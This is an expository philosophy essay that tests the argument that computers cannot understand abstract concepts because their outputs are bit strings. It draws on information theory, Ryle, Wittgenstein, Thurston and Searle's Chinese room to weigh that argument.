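# Can a digital process produce understanding of abstract concepts?

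## The argument and the terms it uses

Digital computers represent all data, from bank balances to photographs, as patterns of two values, which people write as 0 and 1. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a machine could understand anything. Part of the dispute is about abstract concepts such as health, game or addition, which apply to many different things and which nobody can point at. Some make the bit-string argument, that a computer can never understand such a concept because it outputs only strings of 0s and 1s, and an understanding is not such a string. Their opponents hold that understanding a concept means using it competently, whatever the system is made of.

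### Bits, strings and encodings

Aalto University's course notes *Bits and Data* define a bit, short for "binary digit", as the basic unit for representing information in a computer. It takes one of two values. In a reader comment on Schaengold's essay *Computers Can't Do Math* (2024), Matthew Clarke points out that a chip contains transistors at a high or a low voltage, and that people supply the 0s and 1s. In *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline* (2019), the computer scientist Russ Abbott compares a bit to a light switch. Flipping the switch changes the world in a way that people understand as the light being on or off.

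A bit string is a finite sequence of bits, such as 11101100. An encoding is a convention that assigns bit strings to things such as letters, numbers or images. Boaz Barak's textbook chapter *Computation and Representation* treats an encoding as a function E that maps each object x to a string E(x), requiring only that different objects get different strings. For example, ordinary binary notation assigns 110 to the number six, since 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

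Within one encoding, a string stands for at most one thing, but you can't tell from the string alone which encoding is in use. In plain binary, 11101100 stands for 236. If the first bit gives the sign and the rest give the size, it stands for −108. In two's complement, the more common scheme for whole numbers that may be negative, it stands for −20. It could also be part of a picture. Programming languages resolve this ambiguity by keeping a separate record of the type of thing each string stands for.

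Barak adds that 0 and 1 are used for convenience, and that any finite set of symbols would work. An argument that depends on bits therefore applies equally to English prose, which is also written with a finite set of symbols.

### Digital processes and their outputs

A digital process moves by rule between a finite number of distinct states, whereas an analog process varies continuously. The standard model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A head reads one square of a tape at a time, then writes, erases or moves, following a fixed table of instructions. The table, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what happens next, which leaves no room for judgement, as Velarde-Mayol (2021) remarks in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Intellect*. *The Mode of Computing* (2019) holds that all the knowledge in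 such a machine takes the form of strings of symbols. Eldred (2012), in *Turing's cyberworld of timelessly copulating bit-strings*, describes the programmable computer as a device in which one bit string, the program, works on another, the data, to generate a third.

That third string is the output, which the process delivers to its surroundings, unlike the states it passes through on the way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether solitaire is a game, and it replies "Yes". In the usual encoding for English text, which uses eight bits per letter, the program outputs the 24 bits 01011001 01100101 01110011, and a screen turns them into visible shapes. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of AI, distinguishes an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure from the physical object that people see, hear or feel. The output is a bit string only under the abstract description,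 since physically it is light from a screen, sound from a loudspeaker or the movement of a robot's arm.

### Abstract concepts

An abstract concept is one whose instances share no single look or location. A newborn, a marathon runner and a woman of ninety may all be in good health without resembling one another. Velarde-Mayol makes the traditional observation that the general idea of a human being is neither tall nor short, yet applies to tall and short people alike. Abbott holds that nobody can display an abstraction at all. His example is Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to the characters of the world's scripts. The standard includes a name and sample shapes for the letter A, but none of those shapes is the letter itself.

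Understanding an abstract concept such as health means grasping what it covers and how it relates to other concepts. Someone who understands health knows that a runner with an undetected tumour is not healthy, that health comes in degrees, and that it is the aim of medicine. Someone who understands what games are can recognise an unfamiliar one and perhaps invent another. Philosophers disagree over whether this kind of understanding is a state, an ability or an experience.

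### The argument in four steps

1. Every output of a digital process is a bit string.
2. An understanding of an abstract concept is not a bit string.
3. So no output of a digital process is an understanding of an abstract concept.
4. So no digital process can produce or have an understanding of an abstract concept.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is acceptable if outputs are described abstractly. Step 2 is hard to deny, but it shows little, because the same holds of nearly everything that people encode. For example, the number six is not the string 110, and a song is not the file that stores it. If step 3 counts against machine understanding, the same reasoning counts against machine arithmetic, since no digital output is a number. Schaengold does hold that computers only simulate arithmetic, but for other reasons. The more common view is that a calculator adds and that its display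 shows the sum in encoded form.

A related mistake is to infer what an encoded thing can be about from the bits that encode it. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole has the limits of its parts. Bits can encode a picture of flowers without making the picture any more numerical. Human brains run on chemicals such as norepinephrine, yet people think about much besides chemistry. The argument is sound on this point, but being about something is not enough for understanding, since a photograph of a flower is about a flower and understands nothing.

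The larger problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. What a system outputs is a separate question from what state it is in. A kettle outputs steam, which is not a temperature, but the kettle still has a temperature. Computer scientists make a similar distinction. Barak separates the specification of a task, which fixes the output for each input, from its implementation, which is how a program produces that output. For example, one program may multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. They always give the same answers but pass through different states.

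A defender can try to close the gap by widening step 1 to include a computer's memory, which also holds only bit strings. A thought experiment by Briggs in *The Limitations Of AI* supports this move. Suppose someone writes down the machine's complete state at every tick of its clock, one page per tick, and flips through the pages like a flip book. Briggs asks why the computer should be conscious or intelligent if the flipped pages are not. He sees no essential difference between the pages, the silicon machine and a copy of it built from wood and running water.

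In a running machine, wooden or silicon, each state causes the next, so changing one bit can change everything afterwards, whereas changing a page in a written record of those states leaves the later pages as they were. Abbott likewise distinguishes the execution of a program from its text and from any description of how it runs. Causal order may or may not be enough for understanding, but a running process is more than a collection of strings, so the remark that an understanding is not a string does not show that such a process can't produce understanding.

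The argument therefore needs another premise, and the literature has three candidates:

- **Bits have no meaning of their own.** People give them meaning by reading them. The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of this premise, and the AI researcher Alexander Lerchner has more recently argued along similar lines.
- **No physical process is definite enough.** Nothing physical follows one exact abstract rule as opposed to others that would give the same results so far. James Ross built an argument on this premise, which Feser (2013) defends in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*.
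- **Concepts resist specification.** No finite set of rules captures what counts as healthy or as a game, so no program can contain the concept.

Any of these would change the character of the argument. If bits mean nothing by themselves and understanding requires meaning, the conclusion follows without steps 1 to 3 or any comparison between an understanding and a string. A forum commenter, FlowVoid (2023), in effect makes this substitution by replacing talk of "abstract understanding" with Searle's distinction between syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (what they mean). Ross's premise covers brains as well as computers, and he concluded that the intellect is not material. Anyone who thinks that a brain is a physical system that understands cannot use his premise against machines alone. The difficulty of specifying concepts counts most directly against programs that work from written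 definitions, and much less clearly against systems that learn from examples.

### Who has argued in this way

The four steps seem to have no canonical published statement. Loosely related arguments use one or two of them and usually rely on a premise about meaning.

Eldred comes closest to step 1, describing strings that act on strings to produce strings. He denies that machines understand because, he says, only a human being can see information as information. He published the essay himself after a journal's reviewers rejected it. Clarke observes that people read the same string sometimes as numbers and sometimes as letters, and concludes that a computer contains no numbers at all. Egnor (2020), in *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work*, holds that every thought is about something, while computation has no meaning in itself. A pseudonymous forum writer,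 AIkonoklazt, argues that even a robot that senses its surroundings must encode what it senses, and that the symbols lose their connection to the world at that point.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser defines intelligence as the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that AI programs merely simulate these capacities, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols. This argument also relies on meaning, and it makes no use of the fact that an understanding is not a string.

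Velarde-Mayol argues that abstractions exist only in the intellect and are not part of physical reality, so no physical system can form one. The argument does not depend on the system being digital, and he applies it to the brain too. His main illustration is an experiment he attributes to Ivan Pavlov. A chimpanzee on a raft had learned to put out a fire with water from a tank and to cool itself with water from the lake. To reach food behind a flame, it crossed to a second raft to fetch water from the tank, and it did not think to use lake water even when the tank was empty. Velarde-Mayol infers that the chimpanzee had no general concept of water.

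The inference is plausible for the chimpanzee, but the experiment tests whether an animal can carry knowledge from one setting to another, and a machine might pass such a test. The argument also assumes that a system must contain something abstract in order to have an abstract concept. Velarde-Mayol notes that knowing what fire is does not burn the knower. He takes this to show that knowledge is immaterial, but it fits equally well with the idea that a state can stand for something without sharing its properties. In a related argument, The Great Ideas (2022) concedes that rats can learn to respond to triangles in general and that machines have had some success in sorting shapes, so defenders of that argument must also explain what human concepts involve beyond these abilities.

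### Kuczynski on expressions and concepts

The closest published relative of the bit-string argument is *Another argument against the thesis that there is a language of thought*, by the philosopher John-Michael Kuczynski (2004). In it, he argues against the hypothesis, associated with Jerry Fodor, that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. According to Kuczynski, nobody can have the concept of a red object without the concept of an extended object, one that takes up space, yet the word "red" does not contain the word "extended". Concepts depend on one another in ways that the corresponding words do not, and he thinks this must be so in any language, because expressions are digital structures and concepts are not. A person's conceptual abilities therefore cannot interact in anything like the way expressions do. He concludes that human thought neither is nor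 resembles the digital computation in a computer.

This gives a reason for step 2 that the argument alone lacks, namely that a concept, unlike a string, comes with connections to other concepts. But Kuczynski's conclusion is about how people think. Getting from there to step 4 requires the further assumption that nothing could understand a concept differently from the way people do.

He also moves quickly from claims about words to claims about everything digital. A program may have a rule that anything it marks as red it also marks as extended. The program then contains the connection, although neither word contains the other. Some encodings also make such connections visible. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the string 110 shows that six is even, which the word "six" does not. Kuczynski could answer that a program with a rule for marking items still doesn't grasp why red things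 must be extended, but that is a different objection from the one about digital structure. Some cognitive scientists also disagree with his conclusion. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that people have several internal languages of thought, similar to computer languages, which combine a small set of symbols into mental programs for domains such as mathematics and music.

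Two years later, Kuczynski (2006) turned to the process itself in *Two Concepts of “Form” and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*. A machine can easily put "Q" after "P" and "if P then Q", but to infer Q, a thinker must recognise that it follows. Kuczynski rejects Fodor's reply that some inferences depend on the form of the symbols alone, because physical shape does not fix logical form. In a language just like English except that "and" and "or" swap meanings, the same marks would make different statements, and a logical truth could become a falsehood. Anyone who works with logical form must already know what the words mean, so computing in the full sense presupposes understanding and cannot explain it. This argument is about inner states, as the move from step 3 to step 4 requires, and it relies on the premise that symbols have no meaning of their own.

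### The rival view

Others judge understanding by competence. In a *Nature* article that Feser quotes, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues start from the idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. For the concept of health, such tasks would include sorting cases of health and illness, drawing the right inferences from them, and explaining the verdicts. Feser objects that mimicry could meet this definition as well as intelligence could. He compares it to stage magic, which isn't real magic, however good the trick, because of the methods used. A reader of his post replied that a computer able to do any human job would change the world just as much, whatever we called it.

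A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, an academic mailing list, holds that representation emerges in the behaviour of the whole system, regardless of what the bits inside it are doing. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. He argues that because computability is a logical or mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

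Competence is a pattern in a system's outputs over many inputs, so a single bit string is almost no evidence of it. A system that can tell games from other pastimes and a system that answers "Yes" to everything both give the same 24 bits, "Yes", in answer to the question about solitaire.

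## Whether understanding is an output of anything, human or machine

Suppose someone asks the chatbot about chess and it replies, "Chess is a game". The sentence has 15 characters, including spaces, which take up 120 bits at eight bits per character. The twelfth group of eight bits is 01100111. In the usual encoding for English text, this group stands for the letter g. In plain binary it stands for 103 (64 + 32 + 4 + 2 + 1), and in a black-and-white photograph it might stand for a dark grey dot.

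### What an encoding preserves

The encoding preserves the characters and their order, so anyone with the table of codes can recover the sentence exactly. The reader has to supply that table, along with a knowledge of English and some familiarity with chess. Similarity between strings is also a poor guide to similarity in meaning. Changing the last bit of the letter m from 1 to 0 turns the sentence into "Chess is a gale", which is false, though only one of the 120 bits has changed. The German "Schach ist ein Spiel" means the same as the English but takes 160 bits.

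Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, acknowledged on the first page of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that messages often have meaning, but wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph has to carry whatever message a customer hands in, so its designer needs to know how many messages are possible and how likely each one is. Shannon therefore measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A choice among 32 equally likely teletype symbols carries five bits, because 2⁵ = 32. If some symbols are more likely than others, the average is lower.

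The word "bit" can thus mean either a place in a string that holds a 0 or a 1, or an amount of uncertainty removed. Shannon later estimated that English is so predictable that each further character removes only about one bit of uncertainty on average. By that estimate, a sentence that takes up 120 bits of storage carries about 15 bits of information.

Neither figure measures meaning. Warren Weaver pointed out in his *Introduction* to Shannon's theory that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review article, distinguishes information theory, which deals with whole sets of messages, from the study of cognition, which deals with a particular message.

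Shannon's remark only described what an engineer can ignore. He did not hold that strings of symbols have no meaning, so the remark does not support the bit-string argument. Weaver added that the engineering side of communication may still bear on questions of meaning.

### Speech, writing and gesture in bits

People's outputs can be digitized too. To record speech, a microphone turns the sound into a varying voltage, and a converter measures the voltage thousands of times a second and rounds each measurement to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) cite Shannon's theorem that samples taken at twice the highest frequency in a signal are enough to rebuild it without loss. Rounding does lose some information, but each extra bit per sample halves the gap between levels, so an engineer can make the error as small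 as needed. Traditional digital telephony uses 8,000 samples a second at eight bits each, or 64,000 bits per second. Ma and Narayanan also cite research in which listeners could not tell finer recordings from CD-quality ones.

Writing already consists of separate characters. A camera can capture gestures, and Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality video stream at roughly 8 million bits per second.

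Most of the bits in such a recording don't affect what a person is communicating, so researchers have tried to count only the ones that do. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, did this for speech in 17 languages. They recorded 170 native speakers reading aloud 15 texts with much the same content in every language, about 240,000 syllables in all. The speakers averaged 6.63 syllables per second, not counting pauses longer than 150 milliseconds.

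They used separate collections of written text to calculate how hard it is to guess each syllable in a word from the one before it. The result ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from the French research agency, explains that five bits correspond to a guess among 32 possible syllables and eight bits to a guess among 256. Multiplying speed by bits per syllable gave an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the languages differ less in information rate than in speed.

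Coupé and colleagues had the speakers read each text several times beforehand so that they understood the situation it described, but someone who read aloud at the same pace without understanding a word would get the same score. The measure does track meaning indirectly, because languages with more bits per syllable tend to need fewer syllables to express the same content, with a correlation of 0.91.

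The figures for gesture are rougher. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, reports that signers produce about two signs per second. It also reports that sign languages seem to convey about as much per second as spoken ones, since interpreters can keep up when translating between the two.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the information rate of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters per word, or 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes each key, since it doesn't affect the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove in a second.

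The same method works for perception and memory. In some competitions, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a player who memorizes the arrangement in 5.5 seconds has absorbed about 65 bits.

| Activity | How the rate comes about | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 300 seconds | 4.9 | Zheng and Meister |
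| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading aloud in 17 languages | syllables per second × bits per syllable | 39 | Coupé and colleagues |

Ten bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the rates Zheng and Meister collected are several times higher, up to 50 bits per second for recognising objects, and their collection leaves out activities such as dancing, for which a rate is hard to define.

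The rates also depend on what the researchers treat as predictable. Zheng and Meister put listening to English at 13 bits per second, a third of Coupé and colleagues' figure for speech. Much of the gap probably comes from context. Coupé and colleagues let the guesser see only the preceding syllable, whereas the estimate of one bit per character assumes a guesser who has read everything so far. A minute of talk may therefore come to about 800 bits or 2,300 bits, or nearly 4 million as a telephone signal.

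### The argument applied to people

Step 1 of the bit-string argument, that every output is a bit string, applies to people about as well as to computers, because in both cases the string describes a physical event.

A voice is continuous, so any recording of it is only an approximation. A defender may reply that this separates the human case from the computer's, because engineers design a computer's output to match one exact string. But an engineer can make the missing part of a recording too small for any listener to notice, and it is hard to see how a speaker's understanding could lie in just that part. Typed text can be recorded exactly, and a chess champion who types "Chess is a game" delivers the same 120 bits as the chatbot.

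The same argument would apply to a chess champion who types. Everything the champion types is a bit string, and an understanding is not a bit string, so nothing the champion types is an understanding. By the same inference, the champion can't produce or have an understanding of chess, which is absurd. If the inference fails for people, it can succeed for computers only because of some further difference between the two, and the argument doesn't include one. This doesn't show that computers understand anything, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

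The obvious answer is that people have understanding behind their outputs. The champion types the sentence because she knows what chess is, and she would know it even if she typed nothing. Research by Zheng and Meister helps support this answer. They estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second while behaviour uses about ten, so very little of what happens inside a person reaches the output.

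This is a good answer, but it changes the subject of the dispute. On this view, understanding is in the person, and a machine without understanding could produce the same string as the champion. The question is now whether a computer has anything comparable in its inner states, which steps 1 to 3 don't address.

Widening step 1 to include a computer's memory doesn't help, because neuroscientists also measure the brain's internal traffic in bits. Zheng and Meister report about 270 bits per second for a single light-sensitive cell in the eye and about two bits for each electrical pulse that one neuron sends to another. A typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. As *Computation and Representation* notes, even the brain stores only a representation of what the senses take in. The defender may insist that a brain can merely be described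 in bits, whereas a computer really runs on them. This difference may be important, but the defender would have to show that with an argument about how inner states work and where they get their meaning.

People also know from their own experience what understanding is like, and they have good reason to think other people are similar, but nobody has that kind of evidence about a computer. This lack of evidence is a better reason for caution about machines than anything in the bit-string argument, though it also concerns what lies behind the output.

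### Ryle on category mistakes

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described an error that helps explain why the bit-string argument can look convincing. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and museums, and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes the university is another thing of the same sort, when it is the way they all work together. Ryle called this a category mistake, and used the term to criticize the idea that the mind is a second, hidden thing inside the body. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, he held that people make the same mistake when they treat intelligence as separate from a person's abilities and dispositions.

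On this view, step 2 is true, just as it is true that no single Oxford college is the university. But moving from there to step 4 is like visiting every building in Oxford and concluding that the city has no university. The comparison doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because a film studio could build copies of all the buildings and still have no university.

Ryle also argued against explaining intelligent behaviour by a hidden act of thought. Suppose a chess move were intelligent only because the player had first considered the right rule. But a person can also consider a rule well or badly, so considering it intelligently would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end.

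Ryle judged whether a chess move was clever by what else the player could do. In one of his examples, a drunk man makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or lead nowhere. A good player might have made the same move, but could also play well in other positions, which the drunk man cannot. Ryle saw no need for a further inner event that would make the move clever.

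Fodor, the proponent of a language of thought, objected to how much this would rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* cite his 1975 remark that it is difficult to think of an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. Psychologists routinely explain what people can do by describing processes inside them, and it would be surprising if all this work rested on a confusion. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and a chemist can still explain which features of its molecules make it dissolve. Similarly, someone may agree that understanding consists of abilities and still want to know what gives a person those abilities.

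Functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, leaves room for the question of whether understanding is an output of anything. Many philosophers think functionalism replaced Ryle's approach. *What you know when you know how someone behaves* calls this ironic, because Ryle had already considered and rejected a very similar account of how people understand one another.

Fodor's objection counts against Ryle's suspicion of inner processes, but it does not support the bit-string argument, because an inner state that explains a person's abilities would not be an output either.

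### Wittgenstein on knowing how to go on

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) reached a similar view in *Philosophical Investigations* by asking when a pupil has understood something. In §§143–155 he imagines a teacher showing a pupil how to write out the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The pupil first copies them and then continues alone. One correct attempt in a hundred would not show that the pupil understands the system, but there is no fixed point at which the teacher has seen enough.

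An imaginary objector replies that the correct writing is only a result, and the understanding is the state it comes from. Wittgenstein asks what this state could be. Having a formula in mind would not be enough, because people can apply a formula in more than one way.

He then considers a case in which understanding does seem to be an event. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 might have occurred to the watcher, or he might have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He might have recognised the series, or merely felt that it was easy and carried on with 41. Wittgenstein denies that any of these is the understanding. The formula, for instance, might occur to someone who did not know how to use it.

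On his account, the circumstances justify the exclamation, such as the person having learned algebra and used such formulas before. He compares the word "knows" with "can" and "is able to", and denies that understanding is a mental process in the way that hearing a tune is. Someone can hear half of a tune. But knowing chess does not take up time as a game does, so it would be odd to ask whether a player knows the whole of chess during each move, or whether the knowledge stops between moves.

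If understanding is an ability to act, the bit-string argument is wrong to look for it among a process's outputs, because an ability is not something a process delivers when it finishes. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) argues that, on this view, anything with a sufficiently similar range of possible actions can understand, whatever it is made of.

Stokhof thinks this sets a demanding standard, because people's needs and bodies shape what it makes sense for them to do. His example is a watch that reminds him to stand up every hour. It keeps reminding him when he is ill, because it lacks the relevant information and can't work out what a different situation calls for. He concludes that the watch does not understand.

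The view that understanding is an ability faces a well-known difficulty. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988), the linguist Noam Chomsky described a man who loses the ability to speak and understand his language after a head injury, and later recovers it without any teaching. The man seems to have kept his knowledge of the language even while he could not use it, and if so, that knowledge is not the same thing as the ability.

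A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that the man kept the ability and lost only the means of using it, like a pianist with a broken hand. But an ability that survives while its owner can't speak or follow a sentence looks a lot like a lasting state of the brain, which is roughly what Wittgenstein's imaginary objector wanted. Chomsky's case therefore gives some reason to think understanding involves a state as well as an ability. But neither is an output, so the case doesn't support the bit-string argument.

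### Three meanings of "producing understanding"

To say that a person or machine outputs understanding can mean that the output is itself understanding, that it expresses understanding the person or machine has, or that it causes understanding in someone else. The bit-string argument switches between these meanings, and whether a computer can output understanding depends on which one is meant.

If the output has to be the understanding itself, computers can't produce understanding. People can't either, for the reasons already given, so this limit isn't specific to machines.

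When people say that an essay shows a good understanding of chess, they usually mean that it expresses what the writer understands. In this sense, a computer produces understanding only if it has some, and its output is evidence for or against that. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the output was produced. Shannon illustrated this early on with a simple procedure for imitating English. He picked a word at random from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He then looked for that new word on another page and repeated the process. One result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", a ten-word sequence he considered not at all unreasonable.

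The procedure does not require anyone to understand what the sequence means. A copyist can likewise reproduce an essay in a language they can't read. Teachers who suspect that a student has given an answer without understanding it ask the student to explain it or work through a new example. A computer's outputs may express understanding, but to find out, we have to look at how it produces them and what else it can do. The fact that the outputs are bit strings isn't evidence either way, because a copied essay may have exactly the same characters as the original.

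### Thurston on producing understanding in other people

The remaining possibility is that an output produces understanding in whoever reads or hears it. Mathematics is a useful test case because one might expect a proof to contain everything a reader needs. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a geometer and Fields Medalist, argued that mathematicians' main product is human understanding rather than proofs, and that definitions, theorems and proofs matter because they help people think about mathematics.

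*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that Thurston was defending his own work. The mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used one of Thurston's projects as an example.

Thurston gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computation, and their proof caused much controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand why it was true as well as know that it was. He saw something similar in beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes, then find that the list isn't what they wanted.

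Human authors often fail in the same way. Thurston describes lecture audiences who lose the thread within five minutes and sit silently through the other 55. He writes that one specialist can often explain the solution of a problem to another in the same field in minutes. A talk to the same specialists takes an hour, and the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages that they need hours or days to read. People in conversation can draw, gesture and interrupt each other, but in a paper the author translates ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back.

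How well this works depends on the reader. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. With other parts it was the other way round. He sent notes on the subject to about 1,200 people, and many replied that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. He wrote that an idea that was compact in his head sometimes grew enormously when he put it into a form others could follow.

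Thurston's discussion of the derivative, the basic concept of calculus, shows what readers have to add. He lists seven ways of thinking about it, including as the slope of a tangent, speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, and the result of rules for manipulating symbols. He says the list could go on. He remembers learning each as something new and then having to reconcile it with the others. When people translate these ideas into precise formal definitions, he adds, the differences between them start to disappear. A student may therefore have a correct written definition and still lack most of what a mathematician understands by it.

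Thurston's view only partly matches Ryle's and Wittgenstein's. He calls understanding an individual and internal matter, hard to communicate, but he also says mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and social fabric of a community. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a later post in which he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

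In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but disputed his account of what mathematicians produce. They said he was describing the understanding a teacher might want to instil in students. They thought he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record, which they saw as the ultimate goal of proof. This disagreement about what mathematicians should value most does not affect Thurston's evidence that the same words can enlighten one reader but not another.

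On this reading, computers can produce understanding. If a program displays an explanation of the derivative, and a student who reads it can then find slopes and speeds she couldn't find before, the program's output has helped to cause an understanding. The explanation reached her as a bit string, as it would have in an email from a teacher. Step 4 of the bit-string argument, that a digital process cannot produce an understanding, is therefore false in this sense of "produce".

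A program can help a student understand calculus, but a textbook can do the same without understanding anything. In *From Calculus to Language Game*, Durt warns that users interpret the states a machine processes, and may then wrongly credit the machine with the understanding they supplied. He considers a machine that writes novels, and argues that its dots of ink would not be a novel unless somebody could interpret them. The student's progress is therefore weak evidence that the program understands calculus, and no evidence that it doesn't, since students also learn from teachers who understand the subject.

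## Whether bits mean anything without an interpreter

A student who learns calculus from a program's explanation can read it, and so can the people who built the program. Someone who doubts that the program understands calculus may suspect that all the meaning came from these people, and that the machine only replaced some marks with others. This suspicion applies to the process as well as its output. If it is right, it gives a reason to think that no digital process can understand anything, which steps 1 to 3 of the bit-string argument do not provide.

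### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program and use it. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear the story infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though it doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give answers of this kind, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

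Searle tested this conclusion by imagining himself in the computer's place:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules pick out Chinese characters purely by their shape.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. To them it is a story with some questions about it, but to him it is a series of squiggles.
3. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes out the shapes it calls for. To the people outside, these are answers to the questions.
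4. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell the answers from those of a native speaker.
5. He still understands no Chinese, and has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.
6. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do. So it doesn't understand the story either, at least not because it runs the program.

Searle also imagines getting stories and questions in English. Readers outside the room find his English and Chinese answers equally good, but he knows what the English story is about and answers the Chinese questions only by matching the shapes of symbols.

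He later reduced the argument to three premises: a program consists entirely of syntax, minds have semantics because thoughts are about things, and syntax alone is not enough for semantics. It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The thought experiment is his evidence for the third premise.

*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) explains what it means to call a program formal. A formal system is like a game in which players move tokens according to definite rules. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg jumped over. Haugeland describes a second game, in which the player moves dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. If each of the 33 holes is paired with a different one of the 33 dominoes, every legal move in one game corresponds to a legal move in the other. The two games are the same formal system, which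 could also be played with marbles or helicopters. Which moves are legal doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Haugeland therefore says that logic and mathematics, considered only as formal systems, are as meaningless as solitaire.

He adds that there are other ways to consider them. An accountant can treat a bank transfer as only a change in two numbers, but the transfer still pays the rent. So a program's purely formal description doesn't show that the machine running it lacks meaning, and Searle needs the thought experiment to establish that.

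### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics replied to Searle that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese even though no single nerve cell in their head does.

Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so neither would the system.

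This reply is not decisive. The man can correctly answer a Chinese question about whether the customer ate the hamburger, but if someone asks him the same question in English, he has no idea what they are talking about. Some philosophers think that he would then house a second mind, which understands Chinese and knows no English. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. His objection is fair, but his own evidence is what he would notice in the man's position, and he wouldn't notice an understanding that belonged to something else. The systems reply therefore shows that the thought experiment isn't a proof, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands.

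The size of the task also makes intuitions about it unreliable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. Working by hand at one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce it. It is hard to judge what such a system would understand by picturing a man with a rule book. Searle would answer that speed makes no difference to the principle, and he may be right, but much of the principle's appeal comes from that picture.

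Even some of Searle's allies look for understanding in a whole rather than a part. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) say their own theory is in a sense a version of the systems reply. They take the whole to be a living organism, whereas a functionalist would accept any system with the right organisation.

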